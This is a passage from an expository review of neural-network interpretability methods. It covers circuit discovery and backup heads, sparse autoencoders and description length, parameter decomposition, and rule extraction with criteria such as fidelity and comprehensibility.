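Backup components cause a further problem, because researchers can build a sufficient circuit from parts that the intact model does not use. The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contribute little in a normal run, but they copy the right name to the output if a researcher ablates the heads that usually do so. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed the same effect between whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*, where ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely next token.

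This self-repair is surprising because nobody disables layers when a model is in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues found it even in models trained without *dropout*, a technique that could explain self-repair because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backup parts.

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components. Component a outputs 3, and component b outputs 3 minus a's output, so b outputs 0 in the intact network. If we ablate a, b outputs 3, and if we ablate b, a still outputs 3. Each component is sufficient alone and neither is necessary, so the two single-component circuits tie for smallest. A test that only removes components and checks the answer can't tell these circuits apart, even though only a produces the answer in normal use. To distinguish them, we have to look at what each component contributes while the other is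 present.

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits differ from backups because they are active while the model runs normally. Running A with over 96% of the model's edges set to zero cannot show that A is active in normal runs. Removing either A or B makes the model fail, so each contains something the model needs, but the 96 edges they share could be responsible in both cases.

The three-edge circuit, the smallest anyone has found for the task, is probably an example of a sufficient part that does something else in the intact model. Its only attention head, head 7 in layer 10, is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right answer's score in the intact model. The one edge into the head determines what it copies but not where it attends, so it presumably attends about equally to every word. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it would lower the repeated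 name's score twice and the other name's once, which leaves the right name ahead. If this is correct, the circuit gets most answers right by a crude count of names.

### Populations of heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave up looking for a minimal set. They studied how models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain twelve short sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each unpleasant one, followed by a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, this works roughly as follows:

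1. At each label, about 20 "writer" heads in the middle layers record what kind of sentence came before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the kind of the new sentence with these records, and they copy the labels that match.
3. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Other heads detect whether any label has occurred more than once, and the readers largely ignore the labels if none has.

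Gao and Gao measured performance by the *margin*, the natural log of the right label's probability minus the natural log of the wrong label's. Removing the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head changed the margin by at most 0.12, but removing a set of 24 brakes raised it by 1.90. A search that tests one head at a time could easily discard such a set as irrelevant.

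They also tested whether the heads they had named were sufficient. They kept 67 heads and the late MLPs and replaced the outputs of all the other heads, but only at the end of the prompt, so this tests how the model reads the records but not how it makes them. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the circuit failed, but so did random sets of heads, so the test could not distinguish good circuits from bad ones. When they used values from closely matched prompts instead and added 12 heads, for 79 in all, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin. A set of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads had a larger margin than the intact model, because it left out many heads that suppress the answer.

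Gao and Gao explain the large populations partly by arithmetic. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so it takes at least seven heads to reach a margin of 1.3, at which the right label is 3.7 times as probable as the wrong one. This rules out a single responsible head but does not explain why the model uses so many more than seven. When they switched the new sentence to the other kind, 14 heads accounted for half of the change in the answer and 46 for 80%.

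The readers are also not just weak copies of one another. If they were, a few of them with larger outputs could replace the rest. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 main readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying by eight made things worse.

They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which removes other heads before testing each one, so a smaller set might still pass. For now, they describe each population by what its heads jointly read and write, and compare this with random sets of the same size.

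### The argument from distributed computation

Philosophers and cognitive scientists were already discussing such systems in the 1980s, when *connectionists* proposed neural networks as models of the mind. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that a concept in such a network is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit also takes part in other concepts. Interpretability researchers now call this superposition. In his view, exact laws hold only for the units, and descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are approximations.

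William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion in 1990. They trained a small network to judge whether propositions such as "dogs have fur" were true. Every weight helped to store many propositions, so no part of the network stored just one. But we ordinarily assume that beliefs can act separately. Someone with two good reasons to go to the office may go because of only one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that in a network like theirs it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition produced a particular output. If they are right, the third premise fails for such networks in a different way than it does with backups, because there are no separate parts to choose between.

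Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think we understand the code well and the weights hardly at all, and that there may be no compact description of what the weights do.

They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any short list seems to leave out a lot that would improve play. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because most of what a network learns comes from a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no general rule would let us work out such facts. A description of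 the network that leaves out these facts will be shorter but perform worse. The learning rule can be short because it doesn't contain them.

This argument is more convincing for a network's whole ability than for a single behaviour. A model can copy a repeated sequence of words without knowing anything about balloons or clowns, so its method of copying could be simple even if most of what it has learned is not. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test is whether we could use it to write a capable network without training one.

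### Short descriptions of large mechanisms

A computation with many parts can still have a short description. If a thousand components each contribute a thousandth of an average, "they compute the average" explains what they do. Physicists likewise describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, although it contains a vast number of molecules.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with gases applies to brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The readers in Qwen3-4B seem to fall between these two cases. Gao and Gao fitted each head's attention to matching labels with a formula that has three constants per head. With twelve examples in the prompt, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads, and it also worked fairly well with fewer matching labels. With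 eighteen examples, the same constants gave poor predictions. The amplification experiment also showed that three readers cannot replace the others.

Even so, the algorithm fits into a few sentences, and Gao and Gao found it in three models from different developers, although the heads that carry it out differ in number, strength and position. They also built a working version by hand, which comes close to passing Lillicrap and Kording's test for this one behaviour. A list of heads would be longer and apply to only one model.

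The description is short partly because it leaves a difficult step unexplained. It includes the model's comparison of the new sentence's kind with the kinds it has recorded, but not how the model recognises that a sentence about cold soup is a complaint. That step draws on what the model has learned about soup, restaurants and people, knowledge of a kind that Lillicrap and Kording expect to have no compact description.

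## Sparse dictionaries of features

Gao and Gao could describe which attention heads compare a new sentence with earlier ones, but not how the model recognises the kind of sentence it is reading. To describe what a head reads and writes, researchers need units smaller than heads. Single neurons are seldom suitable, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better units. Smallness has a larger role here than in circuit discovery, because sparsity helps define the parts themselves rather than select from parts the network already has.

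### More features than dimensions

Many researchers assume that a language model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks use this extra room to store more features than they have dimensions, with each feature's direction overlapping others.

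Overlapping features interfere with one another. For example, three features in a plane could have directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length 1 at 120° to one another. If only the first is on, the activation is d₁, which has a projection of 1 onto d₁ and −0.5 onto each of the other two. A later layer that sets negative values to zero can therefore recover the first feature correctly. But if all three are on equally, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were on. Superposition works only if few features are on at once, which is plausible for language because most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences.

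Overlap also makes activations ambiguous. Because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the activation d₁ also equals 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and infinitely many other mixtures. Only d₁ by itself has a single active feature. If the network's features are sparse, the sparsest mixture is a good guess at the true one. This is the kind of defence of simplicity that Sober accepts, because it rests on an assumption about how networks store information rather than on a general preference for simple explanations.

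### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder computes a list of coefficients z from an activation h, and a decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ = Dz + b, where D is the dictionary and b is a constant vector. Training usually minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes active latents, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

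The obvious penalty is L0, the number of active latents, however strongly each one is active. But L0 changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Some autoencoders penalise the sum of the coefficients instead, and *TopK* autoencoders keep the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

### How sparsity can select the wrong parts

Suppose a network has a feature P that is on for every input and a feature Q that is on for 30% of inputs, each with a fixed strength. One dictionary has one latent for P and one for Q. Another has one latent for "P without Q" and one for "P with Q". Both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

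| Latents | Average L0 | Bits per input, coding each latent separately |
|---|---|---|
| P; Q | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.88 = 0.88 |
| P without Q; P with Q | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 | 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76 |

Someone who minimises L0 will choose the second dictionary, in which no latent stands for P. That dictionary would suggest that the network switches between two states, when it actually has one constant feature and one optional one.

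The first dictionary has the shorter description length if the latents are coded separately. A latent that is on with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per input to describe. P takes no bits because it is always on. In the second dictionary, one latent is on exactly when the other is off, so coding them separately sends the same information twice. Coding the two latents jointly would take only 0.88 bits per input for either dictionary.

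Features like P probably exist. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than a tenth, or even half, of all tokens reflect real features. These features include directions that represent a token's position in the text.

The same incentive can produce *feature absorption*. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". Both should be on at "lion", but if the "lion" latent also includes the direction for "starts with L", the other latent can stay off. That latent then seems to mean "starts with L" but is unexpectedly off at "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) examined this with first letters in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, and found more absorption in wider or sparser autoencoders.

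In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. *A is for Absorption* detects this with a classifier that recognises words with a given first letter using at most k latents. For L, the classifier improved sharply when it could use two latents instead of one, but for N it hardly changed. Splitting was more frequent at higher sparsity. It can be useful if the network itself makes the finer distinction, but dictionaries sometimes have dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

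### Description length as a remedy

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing autoencoders by description length. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and the coefficients for every input, so with enough inputs the dictionary becomes a negligible share of the message. Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately because they want people to understand each latent without knowing which others are active.

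If the dictionary has N latents and each active coefficient takes B bits, the description takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂N)

bits per input. Reducing L0 usually requires a larger dictionary for the same accuracy, which makes it more expensive to specify each active latent. The shortest description is therefore usually somewhere between the extremes.

For GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per coefficient needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The sparsest possible dictionary, with an L0 of 1, could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Specifying the latent would take about 1,999 bits, or 2,006 with its coefficient. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. With either figure, the 25,000-latent autoencoder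 has the shortest description, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. At high L0, the latents were small fragments of digits, and at low L0 they were nearly whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that occur in several digits. These autoencoders encoded the images themselves rather than a network's activations, so the result is not evidence about what networks compute.

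Minimizing description length discourages some splitting. If features A and B are each on for 30% of inputs, independently of each other, two latents take 1.76 bits to encode. Replacing them with three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" lowers L0 from 0.6 to 0.51 but raises the description length to 1.92 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 25% of inputs, the three latents take only 1.38 bits, so splitting is better. This seems reasonable, because two features that nearly always occur together are almost one feature.

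Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest arranging latents in a hierarchy, so that the sender reports whether "bird" is on only when "animal" is on. If half of all inputs involve animals and half of those involve birds, this takes 1.5 bits, compared with 1.62 for separate latents for "bird" and "other animal". But the hierarchy has an L0 of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the separate latents, so anyone minimising L0 would reject it.

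The remedy doesn't always work. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for each coloured shape, but using nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", reduces L0 from 2 to 1. If all combinations are equally common, coding each latent separately takes 5.51 bits for the six latents and 4.53 for the nine. Description length is therefore also shorter for the nine combinations, even though colour and shape are independent. Coding the latents jointly would take 3.17 bits for either dictionary, and the six latents would then have the shorter description only if we also counted the size of the dictionary.

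Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to choose among autoencoders after training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that such comparisons require nearly equal reconstruction errors, so the method cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size.

### Whether there is one right dictionary

If sparse autoencoders found a network's real features, increasingly large dictionaries should eventually contain the same features. Leask and colleagues call units *canonical* if they are unique, complete and atomic (having no smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

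To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it mostly repeated what was already there. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so small dictionaries miss some features altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

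Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. It described 49,152 latents as combinations of 2,304 *meta-latents*, about four per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. A language model that read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents could pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

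This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary. A network could also have an indivisible feature for Einstein and store it near its feature for scientists. The breakdown would then describe how features are arranged rather than what they are made of. As for uniqueness, Barez and colleagues list instability across random starting points among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

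Leask and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders may be useful. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible advice for detecting or changing a behaviour, but following it means giving up the claim that the dictionary lists the network's own parts.

### Tests with known features

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

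The wrong dictionary also had a smaller reconstruction error at that sparsity, 2.73 compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Mixing features in one latent lowers the error because features tend to occur together. Suppose only one latent may be active and, 60% of the time, a second feature of equal strength occurs with the first. A latent for the first feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.6. Adding 0.6 of the second feature's direction to the latent reduces the error to 0.24. Researchers who compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0 could therefore reject the correct one.

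In two real language models, autoencoders were best at isolating known concepts when L0 was about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which may be too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest checking how much dictionary entries overlap, which doesn't require labelled concepts. Entries overlap more when latents mix features, but the overlap sometimes changes little over a wide range of L0. In one model, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single correct value.

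Even with the correct L0, an autoencoder may not recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common features.

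TopK's success shows that sparsity can identify thousands of overlapping features. The other three methods therefore failed the first test because of how they enforce sparsity, rather than because of sparsity itself. The results of the second test are harder to discount, though its rarest features occur only about three times in a million inputs, and any method would have trouble learning those.

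### Comparisons with random networks and dictionaries

The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers often judge latents by whether people or language models can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described each latent and used the description to recognise text that activates it. In many settings, the scores were similar for random and trained networks, especially in larger models.

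A readable latent may therefore reflect sparse patterns in the text, which random weights can preserve, rather than learned computation. However, Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while latents from random models usually responded to only one or a few. They conclude that the common scores are inadequate, but they do not deny that sparse autoencoders can find learned features.

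Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In their mildest restriction, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. One such autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for an unrestricted one. The random baselines also scored close to fully trained autoencoders on how well descriptions predicted activity (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

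These baselines are only partly random. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have 36% of its squared length in directions chosen by training. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the dictionary completely, one autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance, and another's score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Training evidently matters, but the usual scores are poor measures of what it adds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

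### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Sparse autoencoders describe activations, but not the weights that compute them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try to decompose the weights directly. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for components with three properties:

- The components add up to θ.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
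- Each component is simple, which means that it spans few layers and few directions within each layer.

For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread over many neurons and layers but still form one component. Removing that component should then leave the model's output unchanged on inputs that don't depend on the fact.

Braun and colleagues aim for the shortest description of the components that the network uses on each input. As a measure of their complexity, they take

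Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(θ_{c,l})

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on input x and 0 otherwise, and θ_{c,l} is the part of the component in weight matrix l. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. This measure counts the complexity of each component as well as the number of components, so merging everything into one large component would not shorten the description. In practice, training minimises a smooth substitute for the rank.

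The requirement that components add up to θ also rules out the misleading dictionary for P and Q. Suppose the weights p compute P and q compute Q, so that θ = p + q. The components p and p + q would let the network use only one component per input, but they add up to 2p + q, which is a different network.

Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms from three toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for the same three properties with a more scalable method that tests components by removing random amounts of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extend this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divide its weight matrices into rank-one *subcomponents*, each of which reads one direction from the activations and writes another (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026).

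Bushnaq and colleagues train an additional network to predict which subcomponents are important for each token. They then search for the most harmful way to remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination. This test is much stricter than setting all the others to zero. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, for example, both count as important, because removing only one would change the output. Hadad and colleagues similarly require a circuit to work whatever the other components do.

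The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 per token. Two of those in the second layer were important on about 97% and almost 100% of tokens, respectively. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. The method can therefore find parts that are nearly always on, even though it penalizes their use.

Parameter decomposition also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different definition of use. *Transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP layer, used most of their extra entries. Parameter decomposition has less to gain from splitting because unimportant subcomponents must be harmless when left on. Many narrow copies of one mechanism would not meet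 this requirement, because leaving them all on would make the mechanism's output too large.

The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents with some predicted importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for harmful removals also found some that drastically changed the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible removal. The decomposition reconstructed the model better than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same training objective.

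Bushnaq and colleagues are also unsure that their penalties are the best way to measure simplicity. They accept description length as a goal but leave open what kind of description should be shortest.

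## Rules extracted from networks

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition describe a network in units that researchers must first construct and then interpret. Rule extraction usually avoids this by describing the network in terms of its inputs. A rule such as "if a tomato is red and not small, it is ripe" needs no such units, as long as the inputs mean something to the reader. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such methods and dates the earliest method to 1988.

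### Reading the units or querying the network

*Decompositional* methods derive rules for each unit of a network and combine them into rules that link inputs to outputs. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's outputs. Some methods mix the two.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate their decompositional method with a small network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five properties is an input that equals 1 if the tomato has it and 0 if not. The network has two hidden neurons:

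n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0.

Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so yellow = 1 − red and small = 1 − medium − big. Substituting these gives n₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3), which is 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other tomato. The final sum is therefore 1 for those tomatoes and −1 for the rest, which gives two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big.

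In a deeper network, NN2Rules passes a list of conditions from layer to layer, together with a linear formula for each neuron under each condition. The final rules agree with the network on every possible input. The method needs each input feature to have a limited number of possible values, so Lal and Mithal sort numbers such as age into ranges. They tested it on networks with only nine hidden neurons.

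### TREPAN

A pedagogical method can be used on much larger networks, but it has to choose which inputs to try. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), introduced a method called TREPAN that concentrates its queries where they are most useful. It produces a *decision tree*, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule. TREPAN works as follows:

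1. Run the network on the training examples and label each one with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that has a single node.
3. Choose the node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those that the tree already classifies as the network does.
4. Collect the training examples that arrive at this node. If there are fewer than 1,000, generate random inputs that would also arrive there and label them with the network.
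5. Find the single condition that best separates the network's classes. Try to improve it by adding conditions to form an *m-of-n* test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
6. Add a node for each outcome of the test. Make it a final node if further queries show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that arrive there.
7. Return to step 3 until no nodes need splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

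Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at one node, where the tree's fidelity is 90%, and 10% arrive at another, where it is 50%. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN splits the less visited node first.

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree, while TREPAN can always generate more. But TREPAN draws the value of each input separately, so some of these examples combine values that never occur together in real cases. The tree may then use some of its 15 tests to imitate the network on cases that never occur.

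On four datasets, TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Craven and Shavlik compared the size of its trees with the size of trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. TREPAN's trees had fewer tests on all four datasets but more conditions on three, because an m-of-n test lists n conditions. For a dataset of DNA sequences called promoters, TREPAN averaged 9.2 tests and 23.8 conditions, while C4.5 averaged 11.2 of each.

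### Four criteria for extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four measures of quality that researchers still use. El Mekkaoui and colleagues and Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, define them in much the same way:

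- *Accuracy* is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- *Fidelity*, as before, is agreement with the network.
- *Consistency* is the share of test cases on which rules from several separate training runs all give the same answer.
- *Comprehensibility* is how easily people can understand the rules.

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes a method that evolves rule sets to imitate networks, and reports that the rules were more accurate than the networks on clinical data unlike the training data. The added accuracy is welcome in a diagnostic tool, but the rules misdescribe the network wherever they are right and it is wrong.

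Consistency measures whether two lists of rules give the same answers, so lists with no rule in common can be perfectly consistent. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that only one good set of rules exists.

Comprehensibility is the only one of the four criteria that depends on readers, but researchers came to measure it without testing readers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Schaaf and colleagues use the average number of tests on a path through the tree. Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and use size as a proxy. These measures rest on the fourth premise, that smaller explanations are easier to understand, which only experiments with readers can test.

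### Fidelity against size

The full lists from NN2Rules have perfect fidelity but can be very long. Lal and Mithal shortened them by keeping only rules that apply to at least one training example:

| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened list | Fidelity, shortened list | Fidelity where the network is wrong, shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
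| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Shortening the rule list lowers fidelity by very different amounts across datasets. For income, dropping 96% of the rules lowers it by less than one percentage point, while for cars, dropping 10% lowers it by 5.5 points. The last column shows that on two datasets, the shortened list reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes. This is more worrying, because people often want an explanation precisely when a network has made a mistake. These figures are rough, since the network is wrong on only 1.2% of the nursery cases and 3.8% of the cars, but readers could not have seen the problem from an average fidelity above 94%.

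Some of the length comes from the algorithm rather than the network. NN2Rules always fixes the inputs in the same order, so a rule about the fourth input must also specify the first three. In the income data, each of those has three possible values, so one condition on the fourth input can turn into 27 rules.

A more recent method also shows diminishing returns. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to classify texts, for example as spam or sarcasm, and then extracted rules from them. They translated the models' internal states into words and selected the words that best predicted the classification. A word such as "hate" can appear in the internal states even if it isn't in the text. The extracted rule is a scorecard that adds a weight for each selected word found in the internal states and compares the total with a threshold.

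Across six tasks, fidelity averaged 76.7% with one word, 81.1% with two and 88.8% with 16. Always giving the model's most frequent answer would score 50% to 57%, depending on the task. With 16 words, fidelity was 98.3% for spam but only 75.0% for sarcasm.

Part of this fidelity comes from the model and the scorecard both usually being right. When Gao, Huang and colleagues kept the same words but fitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the model's answers, average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. The original scorecards agreed with the models on only 66.2% of the 281 texts that the models misclassified.

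### How the rule language changes the size

The number of rules also depends on what a single rule can express. For example, if a neuron has 11 binary inputs and outputs 1 when at least six of them are 1, a language with m-of-n conditions can describe it in one rule, "at least 6 of 11".

Ordinary if-then rules join conditions with "and". To describe the same neuron with them, we need rules for all the cases in which it outputs 1. When exactly six of the 11 inputs are 1, a rule that covers the case must mention all six, because a rule that left one out would also cover a case with only five ones, for which the output is 0. Each choice of six inputs therefore needs its own rule. There are 462 such choices, so the shortest list has 462 rules of six conditions each.

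*Parity* is even harder to describe with if-then rules. Suppose a network with ten binary inputs outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one input changes the output, so no rule can leave out an input. Half of the 1,024 possible inputs have an odd number of ones, so an if-then list needs 512 rules of ten conditions each. "At least" rules don't help much, but a language that allows "exactly m of n" needs only five rules, for one, three, five, seven and nine ones.

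Richer rules are not necessarily harder to check. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for ordinary if-then rules, rules about weighted sums and m-of-n rules alike. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no efficient general method is known for ruling out counterexamples, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. However, as with Kolmogorov complexity, a language can be tailored to make any list of rules short. If it has a term for "inputs that the network classifies as 1", a single rule can describe any network.

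Networks that add up many weak signals, like the 11-input majority neuron, may be simple to state as a sum and still have no short list of if-then rules. Rules that use only a few of the signals are not very accurate. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, a rule that looks at one input agrees with the neuron 62% of the time, and the rule "at least two of these three inputs are on" agrees 69% of the time.

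Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, extract rules from models such as those that predict personality from the Facebook pages people like. One dataset has 55,814 pages, of which the average user likes 170, so a rule about any single page applies to few people. They cite earlier work on text in which it took hundreds of rules to imitate a model closely. They write rules about groups of related pages or words, which they call *metafeatures*, and find that these rules imitate the models better than rules about individual pages or words. But they trained the models on individual pages and words, so the groups may not correspond to anything the models compute.

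Schaaf and colleagues train networks to be easier for small decision trees to imitate. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so it can only approximate a boundary that depends on a weighted sum of two inputs with a staircase of many small steps. They add a training penalty that favours neurons that have few non-zero weights and rely on different inputs from one another. Small trees imitate the resulting networks more closely, but they explain these networks and not the ones that ordinary training would have produced.

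### Minimal sufficient reasons

A rule list describes a network's general behaviour, but someone refused a loan may only want to know about that decision. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study *sufficient reasons* for single predictions, which are sets of input values that fix the output whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if it has no superfluous values and *minimum* if it has the fewest possible. Hadad and colleagues' subset-minimal and cardinally minimal circuits differ in the same way.

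Suppose a network approves a loan if

2·guarantor + income + payments ≥ 2

where each input is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, has a high income or has never missed a payment, respectively. Ana meets all three conditions, so her score is 4. The guarantor alone is a sufficient reason for the approval, because it contributes 2. High income and a perfect payment record are also sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone. Ana's approval therefore has two minimal reasons with no value in common, of which the guarantor is the minimum.

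The order of deletion matters, as in circuit discovery. Deleting the guarantor first leaves income and payments, while deleting either of those first ends with only the guarantor. The network added all three, so neither result describes its calculation. Many reasons can also tie for the minimum. If all 11 inputs to the majority neuron are 1, any six of them form a minimum reason, so there are 462 minimum reasons.

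Barceló and colleagues prove how hard such reasons are to check and to find in the worst case:

| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Deciding whether a reason of at most k values exists |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
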